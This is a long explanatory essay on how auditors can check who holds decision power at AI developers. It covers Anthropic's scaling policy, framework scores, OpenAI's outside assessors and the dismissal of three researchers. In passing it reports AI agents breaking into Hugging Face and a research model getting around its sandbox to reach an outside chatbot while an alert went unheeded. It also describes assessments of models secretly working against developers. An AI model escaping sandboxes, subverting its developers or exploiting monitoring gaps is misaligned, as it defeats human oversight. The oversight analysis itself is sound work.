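Many companies keep a way to bypass their own controls in emergencies, often called break-glass access. If Grok starts posting insults overnight, someone has to fix it before two reviewers are available. But a person who wants to avoid review can use the same access. xAI has not said whether anyone did so on 14 May.

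The auditor checks how the access works and then how people have used it. A well-designed emergency account belongs to a named person, expires after an hour or two, and alerts someone else as soon as its owner logs in. A shared account with a permanent password is much worse because nobody can later tell who used it.

To check how emergency access was used, the auditor takes every emergency log-in from the log-in system and tries to match it with an incident and a later review. Suppose Larkfield's staff used emergency access nine times in a year and seven of the log-ins match outages. She would ask about the other two, and compare the prompt before and after each of the nine, because an engineer who logged in to fix a real outage could also have changed another line. She would also check who reviewed each use, since engineers' reviews of their own log-ins don't count.

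A developer often needs to restore a known prompt urgently but can usually take its time writing a new one. If the emergency account can only restore approved versions, a person who misuses it can do far less harm. They could still do some by restoring an old version that lacks a safeguard Larkfield added last week.

### Watching the software refuse

A list of permissions shows what the settings should allow, but the software may behave differently. The auditor therefore asks Larkfield to try to break its own rule while she watches.

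She first gets written permission from the directors and agrees on a harmless change, such as an extra blank line at the end of the prompt. The company may prefer to run the test on a copy of the system. That is safer, but the copy may have stricter settings than the live system, so the auditor should try at least part of the test on the real one. An editor then submits the change in several ways:

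- With one approval. The software should refuse it.
- With two approvals from the same person, using two accounts. The software should refuse this too.
- With two proper approvals, after which the editor alters the text. The software should cancel the approvals, since nobody has reviewed the new version.
- With two proper approvals and no alteration. The software should accept it.

The final attempt checks that the change goes through with two approvals. If it doesn't, the system may be broken, and the earlier refusals are not evidence that the approval requirement works.

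The auditor should try again to change the prompt with only one approval, using the other routes she found through a night engineer's account and an administrator's, because an administrator may be able to make a change that a junior editor can't. After each attempt, she reads the prompt on the servers to confirm that it hasn't changed and checks that the log contains the refused request.

A test like this might have shown what went wrong at xAI in February 2025. If the software had accepted an unapproved change, the design was at fault. If it had rejected it, someone must have approved the employee's change, and the auditor would investigate the reviewers next. The test can't show whether reviewers read what they approve.

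### Logs, later changes and approvers with one boss

An administrator who can switch off the approval rule may also be able to delete the record of doing so. Larkfield can make deletion harder by sending each log entry immediately to a second system that a different team runs. The auditor can then compare the two copies and ask an administrator to try to delete a test entry from both. If one person administers both systems, the second copy adds very little protection. Even an accurate log identifies an account and not necessarily a person, and at FTX it identified an engineer who was following orders.

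Permissions also change after the auditor leaves. FTX's "allow_negative" switch might have looked harmless in August 2019, but by the end of 2020 Alameda was also exempt from liquidation, and its line of credit kept growing. An auditor who checked only once, in August 2019, would have missed most of this. She can ask for the full year's history of permission changes, which would also show whether somebody removed an awkward permission the week before she arrived. She can also return without notice. Between visits, a program outside the administrators' control can compare the live prompt with the approved one every few minutes and alert the directors to any difference. Such a program would have caught the May change to Grok even if nobody on X had noticed, as long as it could read the prompt the model was actually using.

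None of this helps much if both approvers answer to the same person. A rule that two engineers must approve each change to FTX's code would not have stopped Bankman-Fried, because Wang and Singh both took direction from him and could have approved each other's work. A list of effective permissions might have included the two engineers but not Bankman-Fried, who could get the code changed without touching it. To discover his role, the auditor would have had to ask the engineers privately who had requested each exemption. A company can also require engineers to record who requested each change, but an engineer who won't refuse the founder may not want to write down his name.

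## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: what the written rules show

Larkfield's written policy allowed nobody to change a prompt alone, which is the only reason its auditor could object that 23 people were able to. An auditor needs to know the rules before testing whether people can get round them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a useful example because it specifies who makes some decisions but not others. The company published the first version in September 2023, and eleven other developers have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI.

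For each kind of decision in such a document, the auditor notes who proposes it, who approves it, who is told about it and who can change it. A body that must approve a decision can stop it, and a body that the company must consult can at least object beforehand. A body that only receives a report may learn of the decision too late to do either. The auditor also marks every "we", because a phrase such as "we determine" gives a power to the company without saying who holds it.

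### Who decides what

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, gives roles to four parties: the chief executive, the board of directors, the Responsible Scaling Officer ("the officer" below) and the Long-Term Benefit Trust ("the trust"). The trust is a body outside the company's management that can appoint a majority of the directors. Most of the rules concern risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to explain how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk.

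| Decision | Who writes or proposes | Who approves | Who hears of it | Where one person is enough, or the text leaves a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk report | Internal experts | Chief executive and officer | Board and trust, promptly after approval; staff; the public | Not stated what happens if the two disagree |
| Risk report that relies heavily on comparison with competitors | Internal experts | Board and trust as well | Staff; the public | Not stated who decides that the comparison plays "a major role" |
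| Release or development plans that follow from a risk report | Not stated | Chief executive and officer | Board and trust, promptly afterwards | Not stated what happens if the two disagree |
| Release or internal use between risk reports | Not stated | Officer, for "relevant" decisions | The public, if the model is significantly more capable or risky | One person may be enough |
| Halting or restarting training | Not stated | Not stated, unless it counts as a development decision | Not stated | Not stated whether one person can do either |
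| Redactions from the public report | Not stated | Not stated | The public learns that each redaction exists | Not stated who makes or can reverse them |
| Finding that redactions are significant | Not stated | Officer, chief executive, board or trust | Not stated | One person is enough |
| Finding that a model is "highly capable" | Not stated | Not stated ("we conclude") | Not stated | Not stated who concludes |
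| Extra outside review of a risk report | Trust | Nobody else | Not stated | Not stated who decides whether the review is public |
| Choice of outside reviewers | Not stated | Trust | Board, which Anthropic consults | Not stated who picks the candidates |
| Meaning of the policy in doubtful cases | Officer | Officer | Not stated | One person is enough |
| Changes to the policy | Chief executive and officer | Board | Trust, which Anthropic consults; the public | Not stated whether either can propose a change alone |

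Anthropic may have internal documents that name, for example, whoever makes the redactions, so a gap in the table doesn't mean that the company decides the matter badly or that one person decides it. The auditor should ask for those documents and treat a missing one as a finding.

One of the two clear cases of sole authority is fairly harmless, because it lets one person add caution but not remove it. Any one of the four parties can declare that a report's redactions are significant, which is one of the two conditions for a compulsory outside review. But the policy doesn't name anyone to decide whether the model is "highly capable", which is the other condition.

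Releases between risk reports are more worrying. Two people must approve a risk report and the plans that follow from it, but Anthropic doesn't publish a risk report with each new model. For a model released in between, the officer's duties include "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions", with no mention of a second approver. Anthropic may require both approvals anyway, and someone could argue that every release follows from the last report and so needs both approvals. An auditor could settle this by listing every model Anthropic has released or begun using internally since that report and checking who approved each one and when. The next risk report should help with the riskier internal models, because it has to discuss how Anthropic decided to deploy them.

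### How independent the officer is

The policy describes the officer as "a designated member of staff". It doesn't specify who appoints the officer, who can dismiss them, or who they report to. If the officer works for the chief executive and can be overruled by them, the chief executive can make the decision alone even though the rule requires two signatures. At Heartland, the employees who approved the wires also worked for the man who wanted them sent.

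An auditor would ask for the officer's contract and reporting line, and for a record of any disagreements between the officer and the chief executive. If the officer has refused a release and was not overruled, that is good evidence of independence. The auditor learns little from a record with no disagreements, because two people who talk every day may settle their differences before anyone writes them down.

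The officer also holds several powers that a cautious company might separate: approving decisions, overseeing how staff carry out the policy, interpreting it, and receiving complaints that someone has broken it. An officer who wanted to approve a release alone could first interpret the policy as allowing it. Each interpretation may be reasonable, but the auditor should ask for a list of them and check whether any came shortly before a launch that would otherwise have broken the policy.

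### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trust's powers over outside review have grown. Version 3.0 of the policy, issued in February 2026, only required Anthropic to consult the trust about the choice of reviewers. Under version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April, the trust must approve the reviewers. It can also request an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic must brief it regularly, as Anthropic (2026) records in its log of updates.

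The power to request a review matters most, since the trust can use it even if the chief executive and the officer don't want one. Reviewers have to meet fairly strict conditions. Their organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, the people doing the work can't have close personal relationships with anyone there, and the company shouldn't choose a team that depends entirely on AI developers for its income. Reviewers see nearly everything in the report and can publish concerns about how Anthropic treated them during the review.

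But the review may come too late to affect a release. The chief executive and the officer have already approved the report when Anthropic sends it to reviewers, which it does within a week of giving it to the board and the trust. Anthropic then asks for comments within 30 days. The company says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report, and may later require this.

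The trust can't veto an ordinary release. It must approve a risk report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that competitors already create. The report's drafter could avoid this requirement by presenting the argument as minor. An auditor could check for this by reading each unredacted report, marking every passage that compares Anthropic with its competitors, and asking whether the rest of the report supports the conclusion without them. If it doesn't, there should be a dated approval from both the board and the trust.

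The trust also cannot veto changes to the policy. The board only has to consult the trust before removing the powers added in April, although directors the trust appointed might be unwilling to remove them.

### Where a complaint goes

Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose who receives the report, and the options must include the officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect the person from retaliation, and to update the board every quarter on all reports, including those it found unsubstantiated.

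This is better than the channel in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), where anonymous reports went to the officer. Anthropic promised to set up a way to take complaints about the officer to the board. The officer updated the board on substantial cases and general trends, so one person could influence how serious a case appeared.

The current policy has no special route for complaints about the chief executive. An employee could choose the executive who doesn't report to the officer, but that executive may well report to the chief executive. Even when a complaint concerns the officer, the policy doesn't require the director who receives it to be from outside management. An auditor should check where a complaint about both approvers would go, perhaps by sending a harmless test report and asking each director whether it arrived.

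AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, analysed an earlier version of Anthropic's separate policy on these reports. Anonymous reports went through NAVEX, an outside company's reporting tool, and research partners and testing organisations also seemed able to use it. The policy covered only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and other misconduct fell under policies that Anthropic had not published. Anthropic has since added more reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

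An auditor can compare the complaints in the reporting tool with the quarterly updates to the board to see whether the updates omitted any. If the tool contains no complaints, either nobody has broken the rules or nobody trusts the tool, and private interviews are the best way to find out which.

### What changed after version 2.2

The chief executive and the officer also made the final decision under version 2.2, which was in force from May 2025 to February 2026. The main difference is when they had to tell the directors. Under version 2.2, they had to share a decision to deploy with the board and the trust "before moving forward". Since version 3.0, they have had to share their decision "promptly" after approving a risk report. Neither rule gives the directors a vote, but the older one gave them a chance to object, and auditors could easily check compliance by comparing the date of the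 notice with the date of release. Under the newer rule, a notice sent after the model was already in use could still comply.

Version 2.2 also handled ambiguity differently. If the policy was unintentionally unclear, the company would follow the judgment of the officer *or* the chief executive, so either could decide alone. The company would aim to clarify the wording in the next update.

Anthropic made a smaller change soon after the rewrite. In version 3.0, it promised that "separate internal reviewers" would comment on each risk report, which would have kept a report's writers separate from its reviewers. Version 3.4 only requires Anthropic to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback". The change probably dates from version 3.1, whose changelog mentions how the company uses internal feedback and describes the revisions as mostly clarifications. If the same team now writes the reports and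 supplies the feedback, an auditor would consider this change more than a clarification.

Some changes instead gave staff more access to safety information. Under version 2.2, most staff saw only summaries of the main safety reports. Version 3.0 promised the full risk report to all staff with regular clearance, but Anthropic narrowed this in July because of the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. Now at least 200 employees receive the full report, and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. An auditor who suspects that a report omits a bad test result can therefore ask many people about it.

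Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite in a post announcing version 3.0. It said that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had acted slowly, and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards on its own. These are reasons for changing what the policy requires of models. The post doesn't mention the board or the trust, so it doesn't explain why they now hear of decisions afterwards. There may be an innocent explanation, since a report that covers many models and comes out every few months isn't tied to a single launch.

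### Whether anyone has checked compliance

Version 2.2 included the roughly yearly outside review of procedure, and version 3.4 keeps that commitment almost word for word. This is the most relevant outside check in the policy for an audit of authority, because the reviewer could ask whether both approvers signed and when the board found out.

The policy doesn't specify who chooses this reviewer, who receives the findings or whether Anthropic will publish them. The trust's right to approve reviewers covers only those who examine risk reports. As of 26 May 2026, Anthropic's log of updates didn't list a completed review of this kind. The company may have commissioned one without announcing it, so an auditor should ask for the engagement letter as well as the report. At Enloe State Bank, examiners who asked only for the finished report waited months for an audit that nobody had begun.

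The log does include the results of an internal review from October 2024, in which Anthropic found four ways it had fallen short of the first version of its policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced some tests of autonomy without updating the policy, though the policy arguably required an update. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and the tests in one area weren't designed to establish the required safety margin. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk.

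The company deserves credit for publishing these lapses, and none of them sounds alarming. But it dealt with three of the four at least partly by changing the policy, for example by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. That may have been sensible, since rushed tests can be poor ones, but it means an auditor has to check each decision against the version of the policy in force at the time. None of the four lapses concerned who had made a decision, so we can't tell from the results whether the internal reviewers looked for that.

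### Critics and defenders of the rewrite

Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. Their main worry was that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low. Others lost trust in the company because they had thought that commitment was binding. Williams and Freund were less troubled, partly because a footnote in the previous version had already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. They concluded that it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it wouldn't follow.

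Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced a costly pause, so the company had a reason not to admit it. A milder form of this incentive remains, because finding a model "highly capable" can trigger a mandatory outside review. Who makes the finding therefore matters a good deal for an audit, but the policy does not specify who does.

They are more critical of how authority is allocated. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, which they compare to grading its own homework. They suggest requiring the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level, which would add relatively little burden. This seems right, and it would also fix the problem of releases between risk reports. They also complain that outside review applied only in narrow circumstances. Version 3.2, which came after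 they wrote, partly addresses this by letting the trust request reviews.

Defenders of the rewrite can reply that it gives auditors more to work with. According to Williams and Freund, no other leading developer explains its reasons for going ahead in such a structured way. The new policy also contains some rules that a company could plainly break, for example by releasing a model based on a comparison with competitors without the approval of the board and the trust. Under version 2.2, the board had no such vote on a risk assessment.

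### Twelve frameworks compared

The gaps in Anthropic's policy look less unusual beside those of its competitors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, a developer scored 0% if its framework didn't mention the subject, 25% if it covered the subject partly, 50% if it gave moderate detail, and up to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Vague wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm promise. One researcher scored the governance criteria first, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

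A team from SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic came first on governance with 49%, against a median of 20%. A framework that matched the best score on each criterion would have reached 75%, so developers could improve a great deal by copying one another.

| Criterion | Highest score | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Outside audit | G42, 90% | 75% | 50% |
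| Risk committee of the board | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | 25% | 90% |
| Oversight body outside the board | Anthropic, 75% | 75% | 0% |
| Independent challenge to managers | OpenAI, G42 and NVIDIA, 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Protection for staff who speak up | Anthropic and G42, 90% | 90% | 25% |

Seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit. Seven scored 10% or less on independent challenge, and none scored above 50%. OpenAI was among the highest because its Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence and advises the leadership, which can still decide without the group. On paper, the highest-scoring developers have someone who can challenge an executive but often can't stop one.

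The scores for G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came second on governance, need care because SaferAI helped write the company's framework. SaferAI disclosed this and published its reasoning for every score, so readers can check whether it was too generous.

Stelling and colleagues also stress that they scored what developers had written, which may differ from what the developers do. Google DeepMind's second framework named three internal councils that might oversee decisions, and its third framework replaced the names with "appropriate governance function". The company lost marks for this, although the same councils may still meet. An auditor who noticed the change would ask for the councils' recent minutes.

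A developer can also promise more than it does. xAI released Grok 4 without publishing the test results its framework had promised. xAI scored 75% for protecting staff who speak up, well above OpenAI, because its framework commits it to protecting whistleblowers. An auditor would need the personnel file of Devin Kim, the engineer who sued over his dismissal, and managers' messages about him to find out whether xAI kept that promise in his case.

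## OpenAI's outside assessors in 2026: what they may ask and publish

Outsiders working inside a developer could check whether its executives follow its published framework. On 16 November 2026, four months after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to assess parts of its safety work. OpenAI calls them embedded assessors because outside staff will work inside the company for a time. How OpenAI makes its decisions partly determines whether the assessors could discover an executive who decides alone.

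### Who can waive a review or restart a run

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, computing environments cut off from the outside world. OpenAI says its determinations "may be reviewed with our Safety Advisory Group" and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee, which is made up of directors.

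"May" makes consulting the group optional, so an auditor should ask who decides which reviews the group sees and who can waive a review altogether. Under the 2025 framework, the company's leadership can also reject the group's advice.

The committee's power is also unclear. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* describes it as a four-person panel with authority to halt a release. But Kolter, the professor who chairs it, said it can "request delays of model releases" until the company has taken certain precautions. He declined to say whether it had ever made such a request. If executives can refuse, the committee can't block a release. An auditor could check this by comparing the dates of the committee's past requests with the models' release dates.

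OpenAI's September guidelines are more specific about who can veto a training run. According to IT之家, these senior managers should include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they give none of these people a veto over a release. OpenAI also calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", which suggests that many current ones fall short.

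Control Room, the company's system for stopping research jobs, ties every job that runs AI agents to an approved safety case, so the auditor should ask who can mark a safety case as approved.

Ordering a halt seems easy, as it should be. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, a researcher or a monitoring system can tell Control Room to terminate a job. The block applies to that job's ID number, and the rest of the job's code may keep running.

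It is harder to tell who can lift a halt. If a researcher whose job was stopped could register the same work again under the same safety case and receive a new number, that researcher could undo the halt without asking anyone. OpenAI may well have prevented this, and an auditor could check in a few minutes by having someone stop a harmless job and try to register it again. The auditor could also compare every terminated job with the jobs that started soon afterwards. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published figures on how often it has used Control Room to stop a job.

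The person who answers an alert may also have more power than the rules suggest. In September, before OpenAI announced Control Room, a research model got around its sandbox's internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that a monitoring system raised an alert and a human reviewer acknowledged it, but the run continued until somebody shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said the run had not stopped automatically as expected, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped". The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

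If the 30-minute limit that OpenAI set in August for clearing alerts covered this run, the staff exceeded it by two hours. Under the September guidelines, an unacknowledged alert should pause a run automatically, so one person may be able to keep a run going by acknowledging the alert. An auditor should list every acknowledged alert, note how long each run continued, and check whether the person who acknowledged the alert worked for the team that wanted the run.

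### The four agreements

OpenAI chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. METR is a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do and how they misbehave. Transluce is a research lab that studies AI systems and the tests developers use on them. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. thezvi quotes the main terms from the announcements. The checkpoints mentioned below are copies of a model saved during training.

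| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of interventions in training, monitoring systems, approved staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, records of what the model did, and monitoring records, all from that run |
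| Transluce (six weeks) | The quality and coverage of the alignment tests OpenAI runs late in a model's development | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents, approved researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models as they train, to help find and fix faults | Internal models and systems, which it studies with its own software |

Apollo has the most detailed brief. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that models do not show it in demanding tests, that they have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. It will publish two reports, including an account of any questions it couldn't assess.

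METR can set its own priorities, but only within the one run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is narrower than METR's proposal, which was for a broad survey of misalignment. METR had also asked to analyse incidents inside the company. OpenAI and METR have agreed in principle on another assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a sign of independence, but OpenAI may make another offer, which gives Goodfire a reason to stay on good terms with it.

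### Interviews, redactions and attestation

OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can interview, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else at the company approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to an NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who wanted to report an executive in confidence would therefore have to let the company know first. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees not yet on its list.

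Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. The lack of Slack access is a serious gap for an audit of who can act alone, because messages can hold evidence that review files lack, as Mira Murati's did in the case of GPT-4 Turbo. IT之家 reports that employees can give OpenAI's internally deployed models access to Slack, so some of the models under assessment may be able to read messages that the assessors can't.

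Apollo also faces limits on what it can publish. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish claims based on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to them or Apollo can establish them independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

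These terms are better than the earlier ones. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviewed and approved assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. One contract it quoted required written approval before any publication and treated even the contract's own terms as confidential. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of the model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it noted that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. Part of a communications team's job is to protect the company's reputation, so its approval is a poor guarantee that unwelcome findings will be published.

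The attestation rule has a reasonable purpose, because employees can be wrong. If Murati had believed Altman about GPT-4 Turbo and repeated his claim to assessors, a rule requiring confirmation could have kept it out of their report. But the rule would have failed if someone at OpenAI had attested to the claim on Altman's word.

Relying on the company for confirmation is a problem. A financial auditor can't accept a manager's signed statement as sufficient evidence, but Apollo may need one from the company before it can publish what an employee told it. If the employee is describing an executive's override, the statement should be signed by someone who doesn't report to that executive, preferably the directors on the Safety and Security Committee. As Apollo describes it, the rule concerns publication, so Apollo may still be able to tell the directors privately about a finding that OpenAI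 won't confirm. It should make sure in advance that its agreement allows this.

Anthropic's written terms give management less control than OpenAI's in some respects. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the people who review risk reports, and reviewers can publish concerns about how the company treated them. OpenAI often approves each member of the assessors' teams itself, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's reviewers read a finished report, while OpenAI's assessors can run experiments on unreleased models. Mother Jones discloses that its parent company has sued OpenAI, but other critics make much the same points about access.

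### Would any of them find an override?

Suppose Larkfield signed the same four agreements. One evening an executive learns that a new model has failed a test of whether it deceives its users. She has the result marked "not applicable", and the staff start using the model the next morning.

Goodfire would be studying the model's internals and would have no reason to check who approved the model. METR would see nothing unless the model came from the one training run it was assessing. Even then, its records would show how the model behaved and which alerts went off, but not necessarily who chose to continue.

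Transluce would have a better chance, because it can read test results and safety case documents. It might notice that a test with a clear result is marked not applicable in the safety case. But its job is to judge whether the tests are any good, so it might record the mismatch as a gap in coverage without asking who made the change. It also can't publish results about models used only internally, which would include this one.

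Apollo will be there longest and will look at internal use, but it would be checking whether the model had tried to subvert its developers, and the model might have behaved perfectly. If an engineer on the approved list told Apollo what the executive had done, Apollo would need either Larkfield's attestation or independent proof. Any independent proof would probably be in the evening's messages, which Apollo couldn't read.

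So at least two of the assessors might find the override by chance, but none would be looking for it. thezvi objects more broadly that none of the four engagements checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, though he welcomes the engagements as a first step. They address a different and important question, since an honest executive who follows every rule can still release a model that behaves deceptively when tested.

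Transluce's next assessment of OpenAI could come closer to an audit of who can act alone. The two organizations intend to spend about eight weeks on it in early 2027, and it would include information on "how evaluation results inform model release decisions". Its value will depend on what OpenAI hands over. A presentation on how the process is supposed to work would be a management representation. Transluce would learn much more from a list of the past year's releases, with each model's test results, the date each approver saw them, and the name of anyone who decided that a bad result didn't matter.

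### The September pledge

OpenAI had promised more than this. On 12 September 2026, Altman said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to bring in independent embedded evaluators with employee-level access. In October, METR described what such access might involve for its own work. Mother Jones quotes METR as saying that outside researchers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have".

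The November terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who left OpenAI at the start of October, says he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer. Another former researcher, Tomek Korbak, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

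OpenAI says that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. It says it wrote its procedures with their input, to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also presents the agreements as supporting its commitments under a White House accord on AI. UA.News reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would create security risks, involve intellectual property or be technically infeasible.

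Some of this caution is fair. A description of an unreleased model's design would help any competitor, and OpenAI has reason to worry about spying. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions that police had recently arrested a man for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at the company. But these risks don't justify barring assessors from every message. OpenAI could limit them to the messages that approvers exchanged in the week before each release, and have them read those on its own premises and computers. Most of these messages would concern launch dates and test results, and few would reveal how to build the model.

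More time would also help. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

### Why OpenAI dismissed three researchers

Assessors need staff who are willing to talk to them, whatever the agreements allow. On 1 October OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who had all worked on safety and helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation.

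OpenAI's first statement, quoted in The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, accused the three fired staffers of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". A later note, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, described a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had disclosed. OpenAI did not explain what the breach was, but said it had never dismissed anyone, including these three, for raising safety concerns.

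According to the Free Press Journal, relaying the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI began looking for a leak after a September article about the design of its model Astra, which reportedly made the model's reasoning less visible to humans. The company reportedly suspected the three of passing design details to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher, partly through disappearing messages on Signal. Its security team reportedly asked them to unlock their personal phones.

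The researchers deny breaking any rules. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak writes that OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He says that "talking to METR was my job" and believes the real reason was his repeated warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three wrote in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies that Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

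Both accounts could be partly true. Greenblatt was one of the outsiders OpenAI had let in to investigate the break-in, so the researchers may have had good reason to trust him but discussed matters the company had not cleared. Their public posts give OpenAI's version a little support. In September, Balesni had written that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone, and Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but glad to be allowed to say so. The company evidently tolerated these posts for at least a few weeks. It could still have retaliated, because telling METR something awkward might bother an executive more than posts like these.

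An auditor with access to the investigation file could learn more. The file should contain the rule that the three allegedly broke, and the auditor could check whether anyone had shown them that rule before they began working with METR. The auditor should also find out who made the decision, whether METR's report had embarrassed that person, and what happened to other employees who shared similar information. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, but it could show the file to an assessor without publishing it.

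### Interviewing people who may be afraid to talk

Wang wrote that the message to everyone still at OpenAI was that they could lose their jobs for working closely with outside safety groups. Even if the company was right to dismiss all three, some of their former colleagues may believe her, which would make interviews less useful.

Suppose 60 people at Larkfield work on releases and five of them know about an override. An auditor who picks 15 of the 60 at random has a 78% chance of interviewing at least one of the five. If Larkfield picks the 15, the chance could be zero, even if nobody means to hide anything. This is because a company asked for people who can "provide context" tends to offer managers and people who explain things well.

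The right person also has to be willing to talk. If each of the five would speak up half the time, the chance that the auditor hears about the override falls to about 49%. If a recent dismissal has frightened them and each would speak up only one time in ten, it falls to 12%, and interviewing all 60 would raise it only to 41%. An auditor in that position would do better to spend time making people feel safe than to add interviews.

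Interviewing many more people than necessary makes it harder for managers to work out who said what. The auditor can also choose interviewees from the release system's records, including people who have since left the company. Former employees can't be fired for what they say, but they may have signed confidentiality agreements, which the auditor should get the company to waive in writing for the audit.

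It also helps to ask employees where to look. An engineer who would never accuse an executive may be willing to mention that the team ran a particular test twice. The assessor can then request every run of that test for every model released that year, which hides the source among dozens of ordinary requests. If the records show a failed result that is missing from the safety case, the assessor has established the finding independently of the engineer. Under terms like Apollo's, the assessor could publish it, subject to redactions, without mentioning the engineer or asking the company to attest to anything.

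## Laws and public commitments: what an auditor or regulator may demand

OpenAI's four outside assessors can see only what the company agreed to show them. A law can give an auditor rights that a developer can't negotiate away, but most AI laws so far only give outsiders documents to read. Four questions are useful for judging how much a law or public commitment would help an auditor find someone who can act alone. Must the developer say who decides? Must someone independent check what it says? May that person see records and systems and talk to staff? What happens if the developer makes a false statement?

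### Laws that require a description

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing each new model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report serious incidents. The framework has to describe the company's internal governance, but it doesn't have to name the people who approve releases. A sentence such as "our leadership reviews the results and decides" would probably meet the governance requirement.

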